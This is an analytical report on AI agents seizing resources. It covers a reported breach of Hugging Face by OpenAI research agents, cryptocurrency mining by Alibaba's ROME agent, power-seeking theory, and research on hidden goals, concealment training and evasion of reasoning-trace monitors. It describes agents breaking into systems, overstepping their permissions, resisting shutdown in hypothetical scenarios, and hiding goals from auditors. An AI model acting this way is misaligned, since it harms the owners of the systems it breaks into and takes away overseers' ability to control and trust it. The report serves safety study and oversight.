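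The investigators could not question the main research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. OpenAI also chose the period they examined and could redact non-public information. However, the investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and estimated that the transcripts they had covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They took no payment beyond the credits. Several kinds of evidence agree on the finding about motive, and the missing material would have to be very unusual to overturn it.

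The investigation did not cover why training had produced agents that behaved this way. OpenAI's partial explanation is that it had trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents, and that some of this training took place while an earlier message board and unintended internet access were available. On May 12, an agent in training that lacked a file it needed left a note reading "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Agents in later runs may have kept a habit that had once helped. A similar explanation is possible for ROME, but this case has dated records of the conditions in which the habit could have formed.

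### Who knew what, and when

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) later reported that Hugging Face had not known which model was behind the intrusion. On July 17, OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

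Hugging Face had traces of what the agents did, while OpenAI had their instructions and reasoning. Neither company could explain the attack until somebody connected the two sets of records. On July 19, unusual account activity in OpenAI's systems set off an alert. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face on July 20 and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI publicly named its models on July 21, five days after the first disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police.

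On June 27, three weeks before the July 19 alert, OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious network activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI says that leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the activity.

The published dates look inconsistent, mainly because they refer to different events. Wijk and colleagues give both July 7 and July 8 for the start of the test runs. Their earliest transcripts begin at about 21:00 on July 7 (all times are UTC), and OpenAI's log records the first successful connection to the internet at 00:06 on July 8. The runs therefore began on July 7, and the agents connected to the internet about three hours later. OpenAI dates the first message board entry to 16:01 on July 8, while Wijk and colleagues say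 an agent established the main board at about 23:00. They also say this agent discovered how to create entries seven hours before it posted a message to others, which probably explains the gap.

*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, on the link-sharing page skybrian, excerpts Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 14:14 on July 13. But the company says the agents were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days, and OpenAI dates the breach to July 11–13. Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs on an outside sandbox, so the longer period in its reconstruction probably includes preparation. The intrusion lasted about 2.4 days, counting from 04:38 on July 11, when the agents first obtained internal data from one of Hugging Face's machines. July 11 was a Saturday, which explains the early description of an attack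 "over a weekend".

The investigators' full report gives the period under study as June 26 to July 13, but Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, gives it as July 7–13. The longer period includes the events that led up to the attack.

### How often agents overstep

Both cases came to light because something went badly wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how common such conduct is. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. All 19 occurred in 10 runs, or about 8% of the total. With so few cases, and treating the runs as independent, the true share of runs with such actions could plausibly be between about 5% and 14%.

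The actions were also clustered. The 19 actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, whereas a random distribution would have spread them across about 18. An agent that has overstepped once may be more likely to do so again, or a few situations may provoke most of the actions, as the impossible tasks in ExploitGym did. A developer could address the first by stopping a run after its first unsanctioned action, and the second by repairing the tasks. The count cannot show which explanation is right or what any of the agents was trying to achieve.

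### A mining agent with human operators

In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an AI agent that mined cryptocurrency for its operators. The agent served the operators' own purpose, which they hid only from the victims, so the purpose was not undisclosed in the sense used in this report.

To a victim, however, such an agent could look much like the one in Alibaba's data centre. In both cases processors are busy, mining traffic leaves the network and the owner of the machines has no explanation. The Symantec case also weakens the inference that an AI agent that starts a miner did so on its own account, because criminals now use agents too. An investigator should look for a human operator and a payout account before considering whether the agent had a purpose of its own.

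### Comparing the cases

| | ROME | Hugging Face breach | Symantec's mining agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents took | Chips meant for training, in an unknown quantity | Credentials, outside machines and accounts, private data, and part of their own computing budget | Victims' processing power |
| Who noticed | Alibaba's cloud firewall alerted the team | Hugging Face, then OpenAI six days after the attack ended | Symantec described it publicly; the operators knew all along |
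| How long it took to explain | Unknown; alerts recurred over several training runs before the team traced them to an agent | Nine days from the break-in until OpenAI linked it to its models, and over six weeks until outsiders published a finding on motive | The operators needed no explanation |
| How well the purpose is established | Not established; several explanations fit | Well established for the attack, less so for what in training led to it | Established as the operators' own |

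The size of the theft had little to do with how well anyone could explain it. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents and several companies, but it is much better understood than the mining on the Alibaba team's servers. That is because the agents' messages and reasoning survived, OpenAI let outsiders read them, and the outsiders had enough computing credits to work through them. Alibaba's team also had logs, and it could narrow the possible explanations considerably by naming the model involved and publishing the address where the mining software was set to send its coins.

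## Why systems with different goals would seek the same resources

Semafor connected the mining on Alibaba's servers to instrumental convergence, the argument that nearly any goal gives a system reason to gather resources such as compute and money. People made this argument long before AI agents could rent servers. If it holds that broadly, more capable agents should gather these resources more often, regardless of what happened with ROME. If the argument is weaker, how often agents do this depends mostly on how developers train them and how much access people give them.

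### The argument

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that advanced AI systems would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. By a "drive" he meant a tendency a system will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. He assumed a system that considers the consequences of its possible actions and chooses those it believes are most likely to meet its goals. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) applies the idea to a chess robot. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so the harmless-seeming goal of playing good chess gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

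The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the claim in general form in 2012. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, quote his version, in which some things would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so a broad range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list consists of survival, keeping the same goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Bostrom combined this with the claim that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. For resources, the argument has four premises:

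1. The system pursues goals over time.
2. More resources would raise its chance of success.
3. Taking them costs the system less than doing without them or asking for them.
4. It is able to take them.

If all four premises are true, the system has good reason to take the resources. None of them specifies the goal, so the conclusion would apply equally whether the goal is playing chess or curing a disease. But whether each premise is true can vary between agents, and can change over time for the same agent.

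### Testing the premises

A system might do useful work without pursuing any goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, a philosophical critique of Bostrom's argument, points out that most technology performs tasks without wanting anything, and asks why smart technology should be different. He then grants the premise that it would have goals so that he can examine the rest of the argument. Even a system that has a goal might not keep it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a philosophy paper, argues that an agent can be perfectly rational about means and ends without preserving its goals. An agent that may drop its goal has less reason to gather resources for pursuing it later.

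The argument can still hold, because it requires only a system that keeps choosing actions by their expected results for long enough that extra resources become useful. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked on the same problem for days, and OpenAI had trained the agents' main model for persistence. That is good evidence of goals that last for one run, but not of goals that an agent carries from one task to the next, which the more alarming versions of the argument require.

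Extra resources don't help with every goal. Gallow imagines a system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources would only delay the milk. Defenders of the argument usually reply that a system can never be completely certain it has succeeded, so it could always use more resources to check. This is true, but the benefit shrinks quickly. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the system has made a mistake, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. The first check raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the next by 0.09 and the one after by 0.009. If the system considers the resources used in each check as great a loss as a 0.05-point drop in its chance of success, it stops after two checks. It would keep checking indefinitely only if using those resources had almost no downside.

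The argument therefore depends heavily on the drawbacks of taking resources. Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. In his view, Bostrom's thesis slides from the claim that resources would be useful to have to the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Thorstad also separates these two claims in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Some people have suggested to Gallow that the drawbacks of acquiring resources would be much smaller for a superintelligent system. He replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is already assuming something about the system's desires.

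The third premise can fail even for an agent with no scruples. Suppose an agent cares only about finishing its task, and has a 60% chance of success with its present machines and an 80% chance with more. If it takes the extra machines without permission, its owners might notice and stop the run, in which case it fails. Taking the machines improves its chance of success only if the chance of being stopped is below 25%, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Now suppose the agent can ask first, the owners agree half the time, and a refusal leaves its chance of success at 60%. Asking gives it a 70% chance overall, so taking the machines without permission is better only if the chance of being stopped is below 12.5%. If the owners agree nine times out of ten, the threshold falls to 2.5%.

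In this example, owners can make theft a bad plan by catching it more often or by granting reasonable requests more readily. Slow answers make theft more attractive. The researcher who set an agent to work on Friday and went home can't approve a request until Monday, so the agent gains nothing by asking her for more processors on Saturday. An agent may also misjudge the risk. If training never penalised it for taking machines, it may act as if theft carried no risk, even when its owners are watching closely.

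The last premise, that the agent can take the resources, depends partly on permissions. An agent running under a researcher's account needs no special skill to start the processors that the account allows. Getting money from a stranger or keeping a rented machine running after someone tries to shut it down is much harder. The premise can therefore hold for one resource and not for another.

### A small case

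A simple calculation shows how an argument about a wide range of goals works. Suppose an agent can either release its machines, which leads to a single outcome, or keep them, which leaves three other outcomes open and lets it pick its favourite later. Nobody knows what the agent values, so each of the four outcomes gets a value drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

Keeping the machines is best whenever the highest of the four values belongs to one of the three outcomes it leaves open. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value, so this happens 75% of the time. The result doesn't depend on the values being drawn from a uniform distribution. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of those give the highest number to one of the three.

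The picture changes if keeping the machines has a cost c, which might be money, effort or the risk of being caught. If releasing them is worth u, keeping them is better only if at least one of the three outcomes is worth more than u + c. The chance of that is 1 − (u + c)³ as long as u + c is below 1. Averaging over all values of u gives

P(keep) = 3/4 − c + c⁴/4

At a cost of 0.5, this is 26.6%. It is 50% at a cost of about 0.25, which is also the difference between the average best of three outcomes (0.75) and the average single outcome (0.5).

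Leaving more outcomes open helps, but it can't make up for a high price:

| Outcomes left open | No cost | Cost of 0.25 | Cost of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 27% |
| 10 | 91% | 66% | 41% |
| 100 | 99% | 74% | 49% |

If keeping the machines reduces the value of the outcome by 0.5, it is the better choice at most half the time, however many outcomes it leaves open. The best possible outcome is worth 1, so keeping the machines yields at most 0.5, and the single outcome available without them has a random value that exceeds 0.5 half the time. So for the same set of goals, the claim that most goals favour keeping options open can be true when doing so loses no value and false when it loses a lot.

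### The theorem

Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result than the count of 18 arrangements out of 24. They used a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of sequential choices, with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1.

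They define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to get what it might want from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent could earn starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent has no control over it. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale for different values of γ. With rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay in the state forever or move to one other state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

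The proof swaps rewards between states. Suppose going left leads to some set of possible futures, and going right leads to a copy of that set plus some others. If a reward function makes left the better choice, exchanging the rewards of the states on the left with those of their copies on the right produces a function that makes right the better choice. Each function that favours left is therefore paired with a different one that favours right. In the theorem, "most" means that, of all the ways to rearrange a given set of rewards among the states, at least as many favour right as favour left.

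For agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time, only the final situation matters, and the result applies more widely. These agents tend to head for the part of their world with more possible final situations. Shutdown usually leads to just one, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. For example, in one position in the video game Pac-Man, going left means immediate death, while other directions keep thousands of long-run outcomes available. Most reward functions favour staying alive there, even though most of them are nothing like the game's own score.

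The theorem covers keeping options open and avoiding dead ends, but it doesn't prove that AI systems will gather resources. Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their results to conjecture that agents with long horizons would accumulate resources, to the detriment of others. They add that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense would take power away from anyone else.

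Its assumptions are also demanding. The agent must behave optimally, which learned policies rarely do in complicated environments. It must know exactly what state it is in, but most real tasks hide much of that information. One set of options must contain a copy of the other, and irregular environments may not have that symmetry. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) relaxes the first assumption by extending a power-seeking result to nearly optimal policies. But an agent that is nearly optimal for some reward function is still an idealisation, and training may produce something that doesn't come close to maximising any simple reward.

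Turner and colleagues also give an example of an environment in which seeking power is the wrong move for most reward functions. Power is an average over goals, so a few goals that gain enormously from an option can raise it even if most goals gain nothing. A state can also offer more choices and still not be worth the effort of reaching it.

### What Gallow's critique finds

Gallow asks what someone could predict about a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, without knowing anything about its desires. He represents the desires as a function that gives a number to every way the world might turn out, and draws those numbers at random. The draw favours no outcome in advance, and a value is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as the same distance below it. Knowing how much Sia likes one outcome doesn't help predict how much it likes any other. Sia then chooses whichever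 act has the highest expected value.

In a single decision between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either one, so we can't predict which the agent will choose. The figure was 75% in the small case because Sia could pick among three outcomes later, which made the act worth as much as the best of them. If chance picks the outcome, the act is worth only the average of the three, and that average beats a fourth random value just half the time. Resources with unpredictable results are more like the case where chance picks. Extra machines are valuable for their options only if the agent will be able to use them as it likes.

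When there are three or more acts, Sia is somewhat biased towards those that leave less to chance. Averaging over many possible results pulls an act's value towards the middle, while an act with a certain result can be very good or very bad, so it is more often the best. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia's chances of choosing each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance. Sia might leave more to chance by enhancing its own abilities, because it can't know what it will choose afterward. The bias also doesn't make any act very unlikely. Among four acts, each has at least a 12.5% chance of being chosen, provided Sia can care about which act it performs as well as about what follows.

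He finds two further biases when decisions come in sequence. In many such cases, Sia is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them. It is also more likely to choose acts that lead to more choices. Suppose that each day Sia can take that day's prize or wait for a different one the next day, until the prizes run out. With four equally uncertain prizes and random desires, Sia would wait on the first day 75% of the time, as in the small case.

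More choices don't always mean survival or more resources, though. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If Sia survives, it gets the same choice again. Because playing leads to more possible decisions, a Sia that picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it is much more likely to play. Here, a bias towards choices would make the agent risk its life, which is the opposite of what Bostrom's list predicts.

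One objection to Gallow's model is that comparing two particular acts is the wrong test. Suppose a hundred plans begin with gathering resources and only one doesn't. Any single plan from the hundred might be no more likely to beat the exception than to lose to it, but the best plan overall would still probably begin with gathering resources. Gallow's results on sequences partly answer this. In a reply to readers of a draft, he acknowledges that the bias toward early choices with many continuations can conflict with the bias toward leaving less to chance, because more plans pass through such choices but those plans may leave more to chance. He says he has no idea which bias would be stronger in the case one reader raised.

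Another objection is that real desires are not independent in the way he assumes. Anyone who likes a world with a million paperclips probably likes one with a million and one about as much. If similar outcomes have similar values, a large set of near-identical options adds much less than the small case suggests. If the three outcomes left open are worth exactly the same to the agent, keeping the machines is best only half the time. But related values can also give an agent more reason to seek resources. An agent that wants as many digits of pi as possible will value nearly every outcome with more computers above nearly every outcome with fewer.

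*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* asks what it means for resources to promote a goal, which must be settled before any of these calculations. On one account, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more probable. On another, promotion depends on how well the act fits the goal. The paper argues that neither account supports the conclusion that such systems would be dangerous. The problem is less pressing for engineers than for philosophers, because engineers can measure directly whether extra processors raise an agent's score. But the argument still depends heavily on what "useful for almost any goal" means.

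### From random goals to trained ones

The calculations use random values to represent ignorance about a system's goals, not to model how any developer builds a system. Gallow considers it a fair concern that a system trained for a particular task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something picked at random, but he sets this issue aside at the start.

Training can greatly change the chance that an agent prefers to keep its machines. In the small case, suppose developers reliably teach the agent to value finishing the task and releasing its machines at 0.9, while the values of the three other outcomes stay random. Even with no penalty for keeping the machines, the chance that at least one of the three has a higher value is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A penalty of 0.5 for keeping the machines would reduce the chance by about the same amount without this training. Developers could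 reduce it further by also teaching the agent to place low values on the three alternatives.

Training can also make resource-seeking more common than it would be if goals were random, by rewarding a habit of starting extra machines. The argument from convergence would then be right about the behaviour but omit its cause. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

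An agent that prefers to keep its options open may still not want to take everything. In the small case, the best of n random outcomes is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so going from n options to n + 1 adds only 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). If acquiring each additional option reduces the agent's payoff by 0.01, it should stop at nine, because the tenth would add only about 0.009. For an agent to keep taking resources without limit, the value it gains would have to keep growing with its resources, as it does when the goal is to compute digits of pi, or the reduction for each option would have to shrink about as fast as the benefit. Most software tasks can be finished, but companies are also giving agents more research and profit-making work, which has no natural end.

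### From gathering information to seizing computers

In 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt described a scenario in which a trained habit, not a randomly chosen goal, leads an AI system to seize resources. Developers train a future model to look for information useful for its tasks, but only when a user's request states or implies that it should. A curious user then tells the model to collect every fact about physics. It stops after five or ten facts, but the user gets it to continue in a loop and leaves it running for several weeks.

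In the scenario, the model's input includes a growing record of it collecting information, and it continues the pattern. The habit becomes stronger than its safety training. Because more computing power would let it collect facts faster, it breaks into other people's machines to run thousands of copies of itself. Later it disrupts power grids and communications to prevent people from shutting it down.

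The steps differ greatly in how well anything supports them:

| Step | Evidence or assumption |
|---|---|
| Training leaves the model with a habit of looking for information | Plausible, since training strengthens actions that go with high scores |
| A long loop makes the habit stronger than safety training | Assumed |
| The model connects faster collection with more compute | A small assumption for a model that can plan |
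| It breaks into outside machines | Agents did this in July 2026, though not to run more copies of themselves |
| Thousands of copies run on the stolen machines | Assumed |
| It foresees a shutdown and attacks infrastructure to prevent one | Assumed |

The July 2026 breach closely resembles the middle of the scenario, because AI agents searching for information about a scoring program ended up using computers that nobody had given them. But their assigned task was to break into software, which is very different from collecting facts about physics.

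The assumption about the loop is the hardest to accept. A model that merely continued its earlier pattern would keep looking up facts in the same way. Breaking into computers is a new way to get information, so it requires flexible planning towards a goal. A model might do both, but its past searches explain only the repetition. The scenario also doesn't explain why the model breaks into machines before asking the user to pay for more, since the user wanted the facts and had already left it running for weeks.

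Running the copies would be difficult too. Systems engineers told Steinhardt that a large model would probably run about a thousand times less efficiently spread across hacked consumer machines than on specialised chips, and might take a second or more per token. They thought smaller data centres were a more plausible target. Steinhardt estimated a 3% to 20% probability that something like each of his four scenarios is possible, and considered this one less plausible than two of the others.

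### Whether agents would try, and whether they could

An agent's propensity to take resources is how often it tries to do so without being told to, and its ability is how often it succeeds when it tries. The two are easy to confuse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), for example, lists both power seeking and autonomous replication as dangerous capabilities, although power seeking is a propensity and replication is an ability.

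The risk depends on how often agents attempt to take resources without authorisation and how often they succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that agents make an attempt in 1% of runs and half of the attempts succeed. Then 0.5% of runs end with the agent holding a resource it shouldn't have. Halving either rate halves that total. Developers reduce the number of attempts by changing how they train agents, while anyone who owns a machine or an account can lower the chance that an attempt on it succeeds.

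RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, measures how well AI agents can carry out the steps of self-replication: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of a computer, getting the copy to run on new compute, and keeping it running. The testers assign these tasks, so the results don't show whether an agent would do them uninvited. Models from early 2025 could rent machines from cloud providers, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that lasted. The institute concluded that they did not pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, though they could already do many of the steps. Later models are much more capable, so this result is best read as a minimum for what AI can do now.

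Tests like these may also underestimate what agents can do together. Each agent that attacked Hugging Face could use credentials, files and methods that hundreds of others had found. But those agents started with large computing budgets that OpenAI had paid for, and they never had to earn money or pass an identity check.

Propensity is harder to measure, because asking an agent for the behaviour invalidates the test. In a fair test, the experimenter gives an agent an ordinary task, leaves a resource the task doesn't require within reach without mentioning it, and repeats this many times. The experimenter should also vary whether the resource would help. If agents take spare machines only when these would improve the result, the argument from convergence gains support. If they take them just as often when the machines are useless, habit is the better explanation. A third version should give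 agents an easy way to ask permission, since the argument assumes that taking resources is easier than asking for them.

The evidence from outside such experiments is mixed. The Hugging Face agents took outside resources without being told to, and ROME's mining may be another example. The UK AI Security Institute's count of 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs is closer to a measured rate, but it covers all overstepping, not just taking resources. In the App Store trial, by contrast, the agent cut its own running costs unprompted. Omohundro predicted efficiency as well as acquisition, so the trial doesn't contradict him. But it shows that a system with a fixed budget may look for savings before it looks for more money.

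Test results may also fail to carry over to ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that recognises a test might leave the spare machines alone because it expects to be watched, which would make measured propensity too low. It might also take them because it assumes that nothing in a test belongs to anyone, which would make the measurement too high. Since the measurement could err in either direction, researchers can't correct it by adding a margin.

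Low ability can also hide an AI system's tendency to take resources. An agent that expects to fail an identity check has little reason to attempt one, and a weaker model may never notice an unused account. A more capable successor with the same tendencies might act on them much more often. To distinguish restraint from inability, testers need to confirm that the agent knew the resource was there and could have taken it.

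## What resource use reveals about a hidden goal

Suppose the engineer establishes that the agent knew about the spare processors, had a way to take them and took them without asking. She still doesn't know why, because extra processors are useful for testing software, mining coins for a criminal or keeping a copy of a model running somewhere safe. The more goals a behaviour serves, the less an observer can infer from it about which goal the agent has. If instrumental convergence is broadly right, acquiring resources is among the behaviours that reveal least about an agent's goal.

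### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives, puts a number on this. For competing explanations Hᵢ and a piece of evidence E,

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(E | Hᵢ) · P(Hᵢ) / Σⱼ P(E | Hⱼ) · P(Hⱼ)

The probability of each explanation after the evidence arrives is its probability beforehand multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the explanations add up to 100%.

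The engineer considers three explanations for the unexplained compute use. All the inputs here are invented, and only the arithmetic is real:

| | Side effect of a task | Human misuse | Hidden long-term goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Chance that the agent acquires compute | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Probability once it has done so | 87% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Chance that it then stores copies of the model there | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
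| Probability once she finds the copies | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% |

In this example, learning that the agent acquired compute raises the probability that it has a hidden long-term goal from 1% to only 1.4%. Ordinary tasks lead to acquisition so often that the probability would reach only 1.6% even if such a goal made acquisition certain. Filling the compute with copies of the model is much stronger evidence, because an agent with a hidden long-term goal is 60 times as likely to do this as an agent doing its task, but only 1.5 times as likely to acquire compute.

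How an agent uses a resource reveals more about its goal than the fact that it acquired the resource, because agents with different goals may acquire the same things but usually use them differently. A search that finds nothing is also informative. If the engineer looks for copies and finds none, the probability of the hidden goal falls from 1.4% to about 0.6%.

The final figures depend heavily on the invented inputs. If 5% of ordinary tasks at her company involved storing copies of models, perhaps as backups, the probability of the hidden goal would end at 15% instead of 37.5%. If that probability had started at 0.1% instead of 1%, it would end below 6%. Engineers can estimate the first input by checking what their agents normally store, but nobody has a good way to estimate the starting probability.

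An observer learns less about an AI's goal when the AI uses resources only to get another all-purpose resource. The agent on Alibaba's servers used chips to mine cryptocurrency, which yields money, and money is useful for nearly any goal. Knowing what the money bought would have been more informative. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, by contrast, used their access to look for clues about how a scorer judged test runs, and few goals other than beating the test would call for that.

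### Why one behaviour fits many goals

Knowing everything an agent did with its resources might still not be enough. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to work out an agent's rewards from its behaviour, the reverse of finding good behaviour for given rewards. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), found that a large set of reward functions can make the same observed behaviour optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the underlying theorem. An agent's behaviour is optimal for a list of rewards R, one for each state, exactly when every available action a satisfies

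(M − Mₐ)(I − γM)⁻¹R ≥ 0

M is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the agent's usual behaviour, and Mₐ is the same table for an agent that takes action a. I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The condition holds if the agent could never do better by taking action a once and then returning to its usual behaviour.

When an agent takes a machine it could have left alone, an observer can infer only that the best use the agent could make of the machine is worth at least as much to it as leaving the machine alone. This is true whether the agent values test results or copies of itself. It is true even if the agent values nothing, because every behaviour is optimal when all rewards are zero.

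Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each doesn't change what the agent would do. The rest comes from watching the agent in too few settings, and Amin and Singh show that experimenters can remove it by choosing the settings themselves. If they can freely rearrange which actions lead where, the number of experiments they need grows only logarithmically. For example, if the agent's instructions mention backups, the engineer can delete that line and run the agent again. If the copying stops, it was probably part of the task.

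Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They were writing about machines that try to infer what humans want, but the mathematics applies to any agent. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. The observed behaviour is then p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. An agent that hoards processors may want them and plan well, may want to be rid of them and always choose the worst way to do it, or may want nothing and simply hoard. More observation can't separate these explanations, because all three would fit even if an observer knew what the agent would do in every state.

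Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards. Any account that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The absurd accounts contain almost nothing else, so they are about as short as an account can be. Reversing both the rewards and the planner of a sensible account adds little more than two minus signs. But a sensible account of a person has to specify each bias and its strength, so it is long. They argue this last step informally, from psychology, and state it as a conjecture.

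Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need some assumptions about planners or rewards that observation can't supply. People evidently make such assumptions, since they constantly judge each other's wishes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions, with enough data, would suffice to infer the rest.

Such assumptions are easier to defend for an AI agent than for a person. The engineer may have seen this agent work on hundreds of tasks where she knew the goal because she had set it. If it usually made progress, its planner works. It would be strange if training produced a planner that advanced the agent's goals on assigned tasks but worked against them on everything else. The agent's choices don't have to be perfect, either. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that an observer can recover the rewards of an agent that chooses with some randomness, given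 demonstrations in sufficiently different environments.

These results assume that the agent keeps the same goal between experiments and acts in them as it would elsewhere. The second assumption is doubtful because models increasingly recognise tests. Chosen tests can therefore rule out many goals, including most of the absurd ones, but an agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test may pass all of them.

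### Predicting conduct without knowing the goal

For some purposes, an observer can predict an AI system's behaviour from its observed behaviour without knowing its goals. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models on misaligned motive (including power-seeking and self-preservation), harmful capability and evasion of monitoring. They multiplied the three scores because they expected serious trouble only where all three factors were present. They then ran 400 simulated cases, counting a model as failing if it completed a harmful objective and a monitoring program missed it.

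The combined score correlated at 0.84 with the models' failure rates. With 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.54 to 0.95. The range is probably wider because five of the models come from one family. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57. The researchers also built the scenarios from the same list of traits they had scored, which makes a match more likely than it would be in ordinary use.

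A score like this could help a company decide which models to watch most closely, but it wouldn't help the engineer much with the copies on her cluster. The researchers use "motive" to mean a tendency to act in certain ways in tests, and two models could get the same power-seeking score while seeking power for quite different purposes, or for no further purpose.

### What a model writes about itself

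The engineer can also ask the agent, read its reasoning or have somebody examine the model from the inside. Bayes' rule applies to these checks as well. Suppose a check would expose a hidden goal with probability d and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, her 37.5% becomes

0.375(1 − d) / (1 − 0.375d)

If a check that catches nine out of ten hidden goals found nothing, the probability of a hidden goal would fall to about 6%. A clean result from a check that catches only half of them would lower it to 23%.

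Asking an AI system directly about a hidden goal can be close to useless. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted a goal in a language model. They gave it documents describing 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that developers use to score answers during training. Some documents claimed, for instance, that reward models favour answers that recommend films. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases. It also began exploiting others that it knew only from the documents, which suggests that it had a general aim and not just separate habits.

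Before it was trained to conceal the goal, the model would admit what it was doing. When asked why it had added film recommendations to an explanation of photosynthesis, it attributed them to biases in its training. After the concealment training, it said the recommendations were simply valuable suggestions, and its confession rate fell almost to zero, even when the questioner already knew the secret. The earlier admissions are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they look, because the model also cited a University of Oxford study that appears in its training documents. It may have been partly repeating what those documents said about models like itself.

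Confessions can be false too. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal activity to try to make them more honest. The altered models often admitted to misconduct they hadn't committed, and investigators wasted time on the false leads. A confession is useful to the engineer mainly if it includes something she can check, such as the location of a file.

Investigators learned much of what they know about the Hugging Face breach from reasoning traces, but newer models' traces may reveal less. The model card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released to selected customers in September 2026, reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, or how well a reader of the traces can spot misconduct. OpenAI's chief scientist said he was deeply worried by the trend, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Gizmodo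 noted that he and other OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

OpenAI also said that models of Astra's class could evade its trace monitors under adversarial conditions. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade them. The company had seen no evidence of reasoning disguised as ordinary, unrelated text, and it found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. The tests are all OpenAI's own, and they mostly show what Astra can do when told to hide its reasoning. They are much weaker evidence that it would do so without being told.

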